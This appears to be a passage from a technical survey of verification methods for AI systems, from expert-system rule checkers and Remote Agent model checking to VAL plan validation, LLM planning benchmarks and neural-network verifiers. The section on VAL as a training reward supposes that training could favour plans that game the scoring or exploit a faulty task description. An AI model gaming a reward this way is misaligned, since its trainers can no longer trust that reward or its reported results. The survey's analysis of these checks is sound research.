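| SAIC | Two systems for nuclear power | Seeded | People with a checker found almost twice as many faults as people without one, in 18% less time |
| Savoie | 207 rules for aerospace fault diagnosis | Seeded, in three versions | Three tools together found at least 61% of faults in each version |

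Automatic checking did poorly in the Minnesota figures, but the checker was very basic and could only compare pairs of rules. The rule base was also small enough for the testers to try every input, which is rarely possible in industry.

The Concordia study better shows what a checker can add to testing, because developers had already tested and delivered all four systems. In DISPLAN, a care-planning program for Britain's health service, COVER found 5 redundancies, 40 conflicts, 4 loops and 17 gaps. In one conflict, a rule set "going home" to "no" for homeless patients, while another set every category of home assessment, including "going home", to "irrelevant". In a NASA program for diagnosing faults in an astronaut's manoeuvring unit, someone had entered "off" instead of "on" in a rule's condition, so the rule could never apply.

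Some anomalies were not faults. For example, a telephone company's program appeared to lack a rule for a case in which a fuse had not blown but the user had replaced it anyway. Preece and Shinghal found that the least useful reports were of such gaps, deliberate loops, and overlapping rules that the program tried in a fixed order. The checks that took the least computation, for conditions that nothing could satisfy and conclusions that nothing used, were among the most useful. The study did not compare COVER with any other method, so it doesn't show whether more testing would have found the same faults.

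The SAIC experiment compared checkers only with people reading the rules by hand. People using VERITE, an enhanced version of COVER, found 59% of the seeded faults. Those using MetaCheck found 69%, but MetaCheck was a simulation of a better tool that did not yet exist. People who had a checker also reported half as many false faults as those reading by hand.

At Savoie, a tool for redundancy and conflict found at least 35% of the faults in each version. A tool for gaps and a program that generated test cases each led to at least 27%. The tools overlapped on fewer than 29% of the faults detected, which is a good reason to use several. A checker can't detect a rule that is consistent with all the others but medically or mechanically wrong, but running the system on a well-chosen case may reveal it.

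Preece concluded that the evidence was sparse. No technique had proved too weak to be worth using, but the studies used different tools, rule bases and seeded faults, so he could not combine their results. He was also not a neutral reviewer, because he was an author of the Concordia and Savoie studies and the SAIC experiment used a descendant of his program. The five studies support the claim that checkers find real faults that developers miss, but they don't show what share of faults a checker would find in an ordinary project.

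### Why the checkers fell out of use

Most of these programs disappeared along with the expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s. Either people stopped writing the kind of rule base that needed checking, or checking failed to keep large rule bases in order. There is some evidence from R1, the program for configuring VAX computers, which went into production under the name XCON. Tsai and colleagues cite figures showing that it grew from 200 rules in 1979 to 17,000 in 1989. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) gives a much lower estimate of up to 6,000 rules. It also reports the manufacturer's estimate that 40% to 50% of its product knowledge changed each year. Even with 6,000 rules, that could mean rewriting about fifty a week.

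XCON's maintainers could have used a checker to find out when a new rule contradicted an old one, but not which cables a new computer needed. XCON was also a poor fit for the existing checkers because its builders wrote it in OPS5, a language in which rules often act as steps in a procedure, so their effect depends on when they fire. Preece explains in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* that checkers treated rules as timeless statements and were not very effective on such systems, which were a large class of rule bases.

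AT&T had a similar maintenance problem with its telephone equipment, some of which changed almost as fast as the computers XCON configured. Its engineers wrote their configuration program, PROSE, in a language that checks for contradictions as people add knowledge. Wright and colleagues compare this to a compiler catching a number used where the program needs a word. They say these checks made the knowledge much easier to maintain, but they built the system themselves and did not measure the effect.

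Accounts of the wider decline also give little reason to blame the checkers. Gill's 1995 follow-up of early expert systems found that most had fallen into disuse between 1987 and 1992, while about a third still thrived. He attributed the failures mainly to management problems, such as users not accepting the system and developers leaving, rather than to poor technical performance. Software Memories' *AI memories*, a commentator's recollections of the industry, puts more weight on technology, including the difficulty of debugging and maintaining rules. The two accounts overlap, since Gill also mentions the transition from development to maintenance. It seems most likely that checking declined mainly because rule bases did, and that better checkers would have eased XCON's problems without solving them.

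### Decision tables, ontologies and access policies

Engineers kept checking for conflicts and gaps in fields where people still write rules. Companies often put their rules for decisions such as whether to grant a loan into a decision table, using a standard notation called DMN (Decision Model and Notation). *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (2016) presents a geometric way to check these tables. If a loan depends on age and income, a rule for people aged 18 to 30 who earn between 20,000 and 40,000 is a rectangle on a graph. Two rules apply wherever two rectangles overlap, and blank areas are gaps. With more inputs, the rectangles become boxes in more dimensions.

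This approach also produces shorter reports. For one large test table, it listed 518 missing rules, which an analyst might read. Signavio, a commercial editor, listed 43,552, too many for anyone to read. Drools, a widely used open-source rule engine, now checks DMN tables for gaps and overlaps.

An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines the categories in a field and the relations between them. The language AT&T used for PROSE and the standard language for ontologies on the web are both description logics. Suppose an ontology states that nothing is both a cell and an organ, and an editor accidentally files a new term under both. A program called a reasoner will report that nothing can fit the term. Editors of the Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for what genes do, run a reasoner to catch such errors before they release changes.

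Access policies are rules about who may read or change which data, and a contradiction or gap in them can expose private files. Amazon's cloud service translates customers' policies into logical formulas and gives them to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. An administrator can then check whether any request from outside the company would succeed, without listing all possible requests. In 2025 Amazon also released an open-source analyser for its policy language Cedar, which can find rules that never apply and rules that others make redundant. In the worst case, solving time still grows exponentially with the size of the formula, but modern solvers avoid this on most practical policies.

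The technique's rating at the shift to learned networks is therefore "confined". A network trained to recognise tumours has no list of rules to compare, and it returns an output for every image, so a missing rule can't leave it without an answer. Researchers can extract approximate rules from a network and check those instead, but if two extracted rules conflict, the error may come from the extraction rather than the network.

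### Contradictions in instructions to language models

Developers of language models have gone back to writing rules, but in ordinary prose. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, is a long public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Businesses that build on a model add their own instructions in a system prompt. Like a rule base, these texts can contain contradictions.

OpenAI's 2025 guide to prompting GPT-5 includes an example that ONCOCIN's builders would have recognized. A clinic instructs its scheduling assistant never to book an appointment without the patient's recorded consent, but also to give urgent patients the earliest slot without contacting them first. The assistant can't follow both instructions for an urgent patient who has not consented. The same year, OpenAI published sample code in which one language model searches a prompt for contradictions and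 another rewrites it. This is close to comparing rules in pairs, except that a model judges whether two sentences conflict, and it may miss a conflict or report one that doesn't exist.

Researchers at Anthropic, Thinking Machines Lab and elsewhere tried a less direct method in October 2025. They generated many requests that forced a choice between two legitimate values and gave them to twelve models from four companies. The models' answers differed significantly in over 70,000 cases. The researchers treated disagreement as a sign that the written principles might conflict or fail to cover the case, then examined examples. They found, for example, that a model told to assume users have good intentions may also have to refuse requests that could cause harm. OpenAI's models broke the company's specification far more often on requests that produced strong disagreement.

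Disagreement among the twelve models is only indirect evidence of a fault in the text, because they were trained differently and did not all follow the same document. Researchers at Princeton and elsewhere had avoided part of this problem earlier in 2025 by giving a panel of models the same rules and asking each to judge whether an answer complied. When the panel disagreed, they treated the wording as ambiguous and revised it. The revised rules led to more consistent judgements on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real conversations. But models that agree can still misread a rule in the same way, and a clear rule can still conflict with another.

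A more literal revival of the old method translates prose into formal rules. In a service that Amazon made generally available in August 2025, a language model converts a document, such as a company's sick-leave policy, into logical statements. A solver can then check the statements for conflicts and compare a chatbot's answers with them. The solver's checks are as rigorous as those of EVA or COVER, but the result depends on the accuracy of the translation, which a person still has to review.

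This recent work has the same aim as the ONCOCIN checker and uses much of the same procedure. In both, a program looks for situations in which two instructions conflict or none applies, and a person decides whether they matter. Both kinds of checker must also account for priorities. In ONCOCIN, an ordinary rule overrides a default one, and in the Model Spec, OpenAI's most basic rules outrank a developer's instructions, which outrank a user's. Such a ranking settles conflicts between levels but not between two instructions at the same level.

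Checking a prose specification gives much weaker assurance than checking ONCOCIN's rules did. ONCOCIN's table covered every combination of the conditions its rules mentioned, so if the check found no conflicts, that set of rules had none. Nobody can list every situation to which "be helpful" or "avoid harm" might apply, so searches of prose can find contradictions but can't show that none remain. ONCOCIN also executed its rules directly, so correcting a rule corrected its advice. A language model is trained on its specification or receives it as input, and it may not follow the text even if the text is consistent.

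For the shift to language models, the rating is "adapted". Developers control a language model partly through its instructions, and a contradiction in them can cause a failure that no change to the model's weights would reliably prevent. A stricter judge might choose "confined", because these checks examine the text given to the model and not what the model has learned.

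## Checking planners and their plans

Comparing rules or instructions with one another can expose a contradiction, but it can't show what happens once a program starts to act. A program that plans and acts may get stuck because two of its parts run in an unlucky order, or it may produce a plan with an impossible step. Engineers could look for the first problem with model checking, which searches every reachable state of a finite model of the program for a violation of a stated property. They could look for the second with plan validation, which checks each plan the program produces without examining the program itself.

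### The Remote Agent

In May 1999 an AI system called the Remote Agent took control of NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Its planner turned the mission's goals into a schedule of activities, its executive carried out the schedule by running many tasks at once, and a third component diagnosed faults. Two years earlier, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center had checked part of the executive with a model checker called SPIN. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes that study and a follow-up.

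Tasks in the executive could make conflicting demands, such as one needing a camera on while another needed it off. Each task therefore used a shared table to lock the conditions it relied on. A background task, the daemon, compared this table with the spacecraft's actual state and interrupted any task whose conditions no longer held.

SPIN could not read Lisp, the language of the executive, so the group rewrote the relevant parts by hand in SPIN's own modelling language. They reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model with only a few tasks and conditions. This took about 12 person-weeks, and the checking took roughly another week. They checked two properties. The first was that a task releases all its locks before it ends. The second was that if a locked condition fails, every task relying on it eventually stops. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of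 events, the second property has the form

□(broken → ◇stopped)

where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually".

Testing is a poor way to check such properties because the order of events varies from run to run. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 ways. A test run tries one of these, and the tester usually can't choose which. SPIN accounts for all of them, but saves work by skipping orders that make no difference to the property. The group's models had between 3,000 and 200,000 states, and no search took longer than about 20 seconds. When SPIN finds a violation, it lists the steps that led to it.

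The group found five errors. One broke the first property, three broke the second, and the fifth only made the program do some work twice. The executive's programmers said they would probably not have found these errors otherwise.

### A missed signal

One of the errors was in the daemon, which slept until something changed. Before sleeping, it compared a count of events with the last recorded count, in case something had happened while it was busy. But an event could still occur between this comparison and the daemon falling asleep, and the daemon would then sleep through a fault it should have handled. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the timing of two tasks.

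A programmer later made the same mistake in another part of the executive, where two tasks relied on signals from each other:

1. Task A compares the counts and finds no new event.
2. Task B signals an event, but A has already decided to sleep.
3. A sleeps until B's next signal.
4. B sleeps until A's next signal.

Neither task can now wake the other, which is called deadlock. The fix is to put the comparison and the decision to sleep in a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks can't interrupt. The Ames group had suggested this fix for the daemon in 1997.

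More than 300 hours of system testing did not expose the second error. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues on the Remote Agent team, reports that the two tasks had raced thousands of times on the ground without a deadlock. Testing did expose many other bugs. Nayak's team counted over 800 found and fixed in six months, although Havelund and colleagues give a figure of 100 to 200 over 18 months.

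The Remote Agent took control on the morning of 17 May. Early the next day it failed to turn off the spacecraft's ion engine on schedule, because the executive had deadlocked. The software had met about 70% of its objectives by then, and the spacecraft was in no apparent danger. The team stopped the experiment, found the missing critical section by late afternoon and wrote a patch. Mission managers declined to send it because it had not been tested enough and the error seemed very unlikely to recur. A six-hour run that Friday met the remaining objectives.

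The Ames group spent the following weekend testing whether model checking could have found the error. They knew only that the error involved communication between the planner and the executive. Some of them read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, which they gave to colleagues without saying what they suspected. The colleagues built a small model in Java and translated it for SPIN with Java PathFinder. By Sunday morning they had reproduced the deadlock.

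### What the 1997 check left out

The search in the weekend experiment was only partly automatic. Members of both teams recognised the pattern from 1997, which helped them decide which code to model. SPIN then demonstrated the failure they suspected, but it did not find the error in the whole program unaided.

The programmers wrote the faulty code after the 1997 check ended, so the check could not have caught it. The Ames group was evaluating a tool and had neither the task nor the resources to verify the whole executive. According to *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN* (2001), the group had modelled services of the special-purpose language at the bottom of the executive. The code that deadlocked was one layer up, in the part that ran plans.

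Ron Garret, who designed that language, gives a further explanation in an interview, CoRecursive's *LISP in Space*. He recalls a formal proof that programs in the language could not deadlock if they used only its own constructs. One programmer could not get the behaviour he needed from these constructs, so he called a lower-level Lisp function, which bypassed the protection. Garret blames himself for not telling the programmer that the proof held only for those constructs. He was speaking many years later, and his memory of the repair differs from the team's report, but the missing critical section fits his explanation.

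If the 1997 check had found no errors, that would also have been weaker evidence than the five errors it did find. The group simplified the Lisp code informally, without proving that the model kept all its faults. Each error in the model was also an error in the program, but the program could have contained others that the model left out. Some simplification is unavoidable. For example, a counter that grows forever has infinitely many values, so the weekend model reset it to zero after every third event. The group later built a tool that replaces such counters with true-or-false facts, such as whether two counts are equal. The tool uses a theorem-checking program to ensure that the simplified model still covers everything the original can do.

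Model checking also does not catch a false assumption that everyone on a project shares. The planner's testers assumed that the spacecraft needed at most 20 minutes to turn, but some real turns took over an hour. With turns that long, the planner sometimes ran out of time before it found a plan. An exhaustive search of a model that limited turns to 20 minutes would have missed this problem, as the tests did.

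### Model checking after the Remote Agent

Engineers still use model checkers on ordinary software that runs many processes at once. After a failure at Amazon's cloud service in October 2025, Younas (2025) built a small model of the software that updates the service's internet addresses. He specified that the system must never delete an address record after applying a newer plan, and had a model checker look for a violation. The method was used in the same way in 1997, on the same kind of fault.

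Checking states one by one doesn't suit a neural network. Even a tiny grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades, has 256⁷⁸⁴ (about 10¹⁸⁸⁸) possible values, and a network may respond differently to any of them. Researchers who prove properties of networks therefore reason about whole regions of inputs at once. Model checking is rated confined at the shift to learned networks because engineers kept using it on the conventional code around a network.

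Researchers also apply model checking to agents built on language models. These agents often write out a plan or follow a fixed workflow, and either is small enough to model. A checker can then test a rule such as "the agent must log in before it reads any data". *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behavior in such agents, and describes model checking as the most common algorithm behind this work. It also reports that no existing system gives a formal guarantee for an agent's whole task, and that most of its main findings rest on only one or two studies.

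The rating for this shift is "adapted" because these checks search a model of the agent's proposed plan, whereas SPIN searched a model of the flight software. The language model may write a different plan next time, and someone has to translate each plan and safety rule into a formal language before the check can run.

### Replaying a plan with VAL

The Remote Agent's team couldn't check every plan its planner might produce either. Late in the project, they identified 25 moments when a plan's structure would change, ran 88 tests around them and found two more bugs. Feather and Smith's *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles* describes how engineers on the project also automated the judging of test results. A test oracle is a program that checks whether an output is right. If an oracle is reliable and fast, it can check every plan that anyone wants to carry out, so nobody has to predict them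 all.

The standard program of this kind is VAL. It reads a plan together with a description of the task in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. The description lists the starting facts, the goal and the possible actions, each written much as in STRIPS. VAL begins with the starting facts s and takes the plan's actions in order. For each action a, it checks that every precondition is in s. If so, it removes the facts that a deletes and adds the ones that a creates:

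s ← (s \ delete(a)) ∪ add(a)

After the last action, it checks whether the goal holds.

The following simplified hospital task is similar to one in a benchmark from *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026). Ann is in bed 1 and Ben is in bed 2. The goal is to have Ben in bed 1 and bed 2 clean.

| Step | Preconditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
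| 1. Discharge Ann from bed 1 | Ann is in bed 1 (true) | Bed 1 becomes free and dirty |
| 2. Move Ben to bed 1 | Ben is in bed 2 (true); bed 1 is free (true); bed 1 is clean (false) | The plan fails |
| 3. Clean bed 2 | Not reached | – |

A person might well accept this plan, because each step is sensible and both beds seem to be in order at the end. VAL rejects it and reports the failed precondition. If the planner adds "clean bed 1" after the first step, all four actions are possible and the plan achieves the goal. Finding a plan may require searching through millions of alternatives, but replaying one takes a single update per step.

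The plan validator VAL was built for the 2002 International Planning Competition. *Validating plans with continuous effects* (Howey and Long, 2003) explains that the entrants' planners produced over 5,000 plans, so the organisers needed a way to check them automatically. The entrants also needed to agree on what counted as a valid plan. The competition used a new version of PDDL that included time and quantities, and developers ran VAL while building their planners to find out what the language's definitions meant in practice.

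Quantities that change continuously make the replay harder. In one of Howey and Long's examples, a generator holds at most 60 units of fuel and burns one unit per minute (the example doesn't specify the unit of time). The plan starts refilling it when it contains 55 units, from a tank that drains quickly at first and then more slowly. After t minutes of refilling, the generator contains 55 + t − 0.04t² units. It contains 55 units when refilling starts and again when it ends 25 minutes later, but halfway through, the formula gives 61.25 units, so the generator overflows. Checking only the start and end would miss this, so VAL has to solve for the times at which the quantity crosses the limit. *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1* (Howey and Long, 2003) reports that VAL could guarantee a correct verdict only for fairly simple formulas.

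VAL needs only the plan and the description, so it works the same way whether a search program or a neural network wrote the plan. Plan validation is therefore rated intact for the shift to learned networks. As with minimum-competency requirements, this rating is based more on how the check works than on a record of its use.

### Language models against planners

VAL became more important when researchers began asking language models for plans. Early models wrote plans that looked plausible but often contained impossible actions, which readers could easily miss. With a validator, researchers could measure how often the plans contained such actions.

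The results have changed quickly. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. They gave the models no tools and accepted valid plans of any length, using VAL to check them. They also ran each model on versions of the tasks with every meaningful name replaced by a random string. The renaming does not affect symbolic planners, because they do not use the meaning of names.

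| System | Tasks solved, out of 360 | With scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner, 2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner, 2023 competition winner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner, common baseline) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The best language model has thus overtaken the best planners on these tasks overall, but not on every type of task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 tasks about making and serving sandwiches, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On the 45 tasks about planetary rovers, Gemini solved only 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The models wrote valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one of 1,729. The totals also depend on the limits Corrêa and colleagues set. Each planner had 30 minutes on a single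 processor core and often needed only seconds, while the models ran on large clusters of specialised chips. Planners are still clearly better at finding the shortest plan.

Changing the names in a planning task still affects many models. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed the facts in a block-stacking task without changing the task itself, and one language model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's small loss in the larger comparison suggests that this weakness is shrinking. Its reasoning showed it had recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone, but even in the other four it lost only seven tasks in total.

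Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used VAL to check single actions as well as finished plans. Their agents could inspect the simulated world before each action, and an impossible action ended the attempt. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan in advance, but the best agent acting step by step solved only 40%. The agents looked at the current state before 7% of their actions. The researchers used older models, from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families, and chose them because they do not reason at length before answering. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about current agents.

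The same experiment included tasks that had no solution, and the models identified these as unsolvable in only 9% of attempts. VAL can't make up for this weakness, because rejecting every plan a model generates doesn't prove that no valid plan exists. Proving that takes an exhaustive search, of the kind a model checker or a symbolic planner performs.

### VAL as a filter and a training reward

Developers can also put VAL between a language model and whatever carries out its plans. If VAL rejects a plan, the system discards it or sends the error message back to the model for another attempt. As long as the description is right, the system never passes on an invalid plan, regardless of the model's quality, though a weak model may produce no usable plan at all.

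Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, used VAL's verdicts to train a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters. The training data contained 40,000 tasks from ten domains, each task paired with a plan that VAL had approved. After this training, the model wrote valid plans for 82.9% of new tasks in these domains, but for none of the tasks in two domains it had not seen.

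Next they took an earlier version of the model, had it write several plans per task and adjusted its weights to make the higher-scoring plans more likely. A plan earned 1 point if it was valid and reached the goal, and 0.1 if its actions were possible but missed the goal. It lost 0.1 points for a failed precondition and scored zero if VAL couldn't read it. This method reached its best results in half as many passes through the training data, but the model still failed on every task in the unseen domains.

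Under this scoring, an unreadable plan earns more than a readable one with a single impossible step, and a few harmless actions that achieve nothing earn more than either. A reward based on a correct validator can therefore encourage the wrong behaviour, though Belcamino and colleagues do not report that their model exploited this. Unless VAL has a bug, a plan that breaks the description's rules cannot earn the full reward, but training could favour plans that exploit a mistake in the description.

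### Valid plans for the wrong task

Suppose the person who described the hospital forgot to say that discharging a patient leaves the bed dirty. VAL then accepts the three-step plan, and Ben ends up in a dirty bed. VAL's result is still correct, because the plan is valid for the hospital as described.

Experts who wrote descriptions by hand made mistakes of this kind too. Developers now ask language models to translate requests in ordinary language into PDDL, so that people who don't know PDDL can use a planner. Models usually get the grammar right but have more trouble with the meaning, and published accuracy ranges widely. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations meant the same as the original text. Balyo and Chrpa (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, report that six models correctly translated over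 92% of goals written by video-game testers, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%.

Much of this gap probably comes from the tasks. Balyo and Chrpa had models translate only the goals, using a prompt they had refined over several rounds. A full translation must also list every object and every fact that holds at the start, and a single missing fact can change the task. The low figures come from a benchmark published in 2024, and newer models may do better on it.

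They have not removed the problem, however. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accepts a translation only after five checks. The file must be readable and use the domain's vocabulary correctly, a planner must find a plan, VAL must approve the plan, and a language model must judge that the translation matches the original text. If a check fails, the system sends its findings back to the translating model, which has up to three attempts. When the researchers compared accepted translations with reference versions the system had not seen, many did not match. They used GPT-4.1 mini for their main experiments and found the same pattern with the much stronger GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

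A mismatch with the reference isn't always an error, since two different descriptions can express the same task. Rosa and colleagues could test for equivalence in some domains, but in others they could only compare structure, which may count a correct translation as wrong. So their results don't show exactly how many translations were faulty, but they do show that passing the checks is poor evidence of a faithful translation.

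Some tests of translation would not detect such faults. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a benchmark that uses a planner to verify that translations can run. Used alone, this check would pass a translation that described the wrong hospital, as long as the planner could find a way to move someone to a bed there.

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) suggests how basic models' planning mistakes can be. In its puzzles, a player has to push one box along a straight corridor to a goal. Models including GPT-5 did much worse once the solution exceeded 25 moves, perhaps because they miscounted the squares. If a model has a 1% chance of a slip at each square, it gets through 25 squares 78% of the time but through 100 only 37% of the time. When models instead described the puzzle in PDDL and left the solving to a planner, the results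 improved only modestly. A planner can easily solve a corridor, so many of the remaining failures probably came from the descriptions.

Plan validation is nonetheless rated intact at the shift to language models. VAL replays plans as it did in 2002 and gives the same guarantee, which always depended on the description. But the guarantee covers only a small part of what language models do. An agent that browses the web or edits files usually works without a formal description of what each action requires and changes, and its testers check the final result with a script or ask another model to judge it. A developer who wants VAL's guarantee for such an agent must first write that description, or have a model write it and find someone who can check it.

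## Proving properties of programs and neural networks

VAL can prove that a plan is valid, but someone has to run it again for each new plan. Automated program proof aims to determine whether a program behaves correctly on every input it could receive. Before neural networks became dominant, engineers had three main ways to do this. Suppose a program reads a number x between 0 and 50 from a sensor and then divides by x + 1. It will crash if x + 1 is ever zero.

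- Abstract interpretation computes a safe over-estimate of the values each variable can take. If x lies between 0 and 50, then x + 1 lies between 1 and 51, so the program never divides by zero.
- A constraint solver searches for a value that satisfies both 0 ≤ x ≤ 50 and x + 1 = 0. No such value exists, which proves that the crash is impossible.
- A theorem prover derives the result by rules of logic, usually with a person supplying the main steps. It can establish general statements, such as that a program correctly sorts lists of any length.

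Over-estimates can cause false alarms. If the program divides by x − x + 1, the divisor is always 1, but a simple analysis treats the two x's as unrelated, puts the divisor between −49 and 51, and warns of a possible crash. Menzies and Pecheur describe a commercial tool, PolySpace, that colours safe code green, faulty code red and doubtful code orange. It tended to produce so many false orange warnings that engineers had trouble finding the real errors.

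### Proof and expert systems

Applying such methods to AI seemed possible in 1989. In *Formal verification of AI software*, a report for NASA, Rushby and Whitehurst (1989) proposed two ways to specify expert systems formally. In constraint satisfaction, the specification lists conditions that an answer must meet, such as keeping an aircraft's load balanced. In model inversion, a model describes how causes produce effects, and the program must work backwards, for example from symptoms to a fault. The report also formally defines consistency for rule bases.

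In *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, Rushby and Crow (1990) then tried some of these ideas on a real program, a NASA prototype that diagnosed faults in an astronaut's jet backpack. Its 104 rules were written in a language called CLIPS. They tried to prove that the program carried out its sequence of tests and recovery steps correctly, but the proof failed because the program worked only if CLIPS tried the rules in the order they were written. CLIPS happened to do so, but its documentation warned programmers not to rely on this.

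Their wider analysis, which included testing, also found plain errors. If the astronaut gave no command, the program looped forever. If two commands arrived at once, it reported that all was well without running any tests. Rushby and Crow reproduced the functions of the 1,500-line CLIPS program in 100 lines of BASIC, and concluded that it was not really AI software. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about expert systems that search and weigh evidence, as MYCIN did.

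Other groups had more success with rules whose meaning was better defined. *Applying Formal Verification Methods to Pure Rule-Based Programs* (Gamble, Roman and colleagues, 1991) adapted proof methods from conventional software. Researchers at SRI, Rushby's institute, phrased each check as a conjecture to prove, such as that a rule-based program always stops. According to *Proving Properties Of Rule-Based Systems*, a series of these proof attempts could gradually produce the specification the program lacked.

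### From programs to neurons

A neural network is in some ways easier to verify than a rule base, because it has no hidden execution order and every step is arithmetic. A typical neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero, an operation called a ReLU.

If x lies between 0 and 1, a neuron that outputs max(0, 2x − 1) has an output range of exactly 0 to 1, because 2x − 1 runs from −1 to 1. A second neuron that outputs max(0, 1 − 2x) has the same range. If a network returns the sum of the two, adding their ranges gives 0 to 2. But the first neuron is positive only when x is above one half, and the second only when x is below it, so the true sum never exceeds 1. Adding the ranges ignores the fact that both neurons depend on the same x, just as in the false alarm over x − x + 1.

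Verifiers have two main remedies. One is to bound each neuron by a straight line instead of a fixed number. Between 0 and 1, the first neuron never rises above x and the second never rises above 1 − x, so their sum is at most x + (1 − x) = 1, which is the true maximum. The other is to split the input range and bound each part separately. If x is at most one half, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second at most 1. If x is at least one half, the second outputs 0 and the first at most 1, so the maximum is 1 in both halves.

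In a deep network, small over-estimates in one layer feed into the next. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) measured this effect when some straight-line bounds were replaced with plain ranges to save memory. The final bounds hardly moved in a two-layer network, but they moved by more than 700 in a six-layer one, where they were still correct but too loose to prove much. A verifier that relies on bounds alone then returns "unknown". One that keeps splitting the problem into cases will eventually reach an answer, but the number of cases can double with every neuron.

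### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

The same doubling occurs in constraint solvers, because each ReLU is either on (it passes its input through) or off (it outputs zero). A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended a standard method for solving linear inequalities so that most ReLUs did not have to be fixed as on or off. The method temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input, then tries to repair the mismatch. It fixes the ReLU as on or off only if the repairs keep failing. Often, fixing about a tenth of the ReLUs was enough to settle all the rest.

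"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" tested its solver on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. An earlier version of ACAS Xu looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was hard to fit on certified aircraft hardware. The 45 networks that replaced the table took up less than three megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLUs and took five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. It scored five options, "clear of conflict" and four kinds of turn, and the system advised the one with the lowest score.

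| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks; no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear" is never the worst-scoring option | Proved for 1 network; false for 35 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear" (two versions) | Each proved for 42 networks |
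| If the aircraft are far apart in height, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer in time for the 1 network tried |
| If they are far apart in height and the last advice was "weak left", the new advice is "clear" or "weak left" | False for the 1 network tried |

The last result confirmed a discrepancy that engineers had also seen in simulations, and they planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures in the second row turned out to be acceptable because the networks were meant to favour repeating their previous advice, so the specification was wrong.

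Reluplex took more than four and a half days of computing for the first property, but it far outperformed general-purpose solvers. On eight simpler questions, it answered all eight in seconds or minutes, while the best general-purpose solver answered only three within four hours each. Because Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, its verdicts could in principle be wrong. Katz and colleagues also left open whether an aircraft that follows the advice will avoid a collision.

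### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 programs that attempted 3,373 questions in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on graphics chips. It settled 3,164 questions, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The ACAS Xu networks are still in the competition, now with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

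The largest network in the competition classifies photographs and has 138 million parameters, the adjustable numbers set by training. Some of the questions about it concern changes to a single pixel. A network's size is therefore a poor guide to what a verifier can prove about it, because the range of inputs matters as much. Most questions in the competition concern local robustness, which means that no small change to a particular input alters the network's answer. Others concern whether a network's prediction of wear on an aircraft part moves in the right direction when a sensor reading changes, whether a network's plan for a power grid stays within the grid's limits, or whether a learned controller is stable.

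Even local robustness is hard to prove for an ordinary set of images. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained specifically to make verification easier, which classified 83.5% of small test photographs correctly. The verifier α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66.0% of the photographs that the answer was correct and would stay correct if every colour value shifted by up to 2 steps out of 255. The verifier ran out of time on another 6.6%.

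A verifier can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the program in fourth place gave 94 such answers. The organisers normally accept a claimed proof unless another program finds a counterexample, so some false proofs may have gone unnoticed. They eventually want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, although its two developers had an AI coding agent write it over two months.

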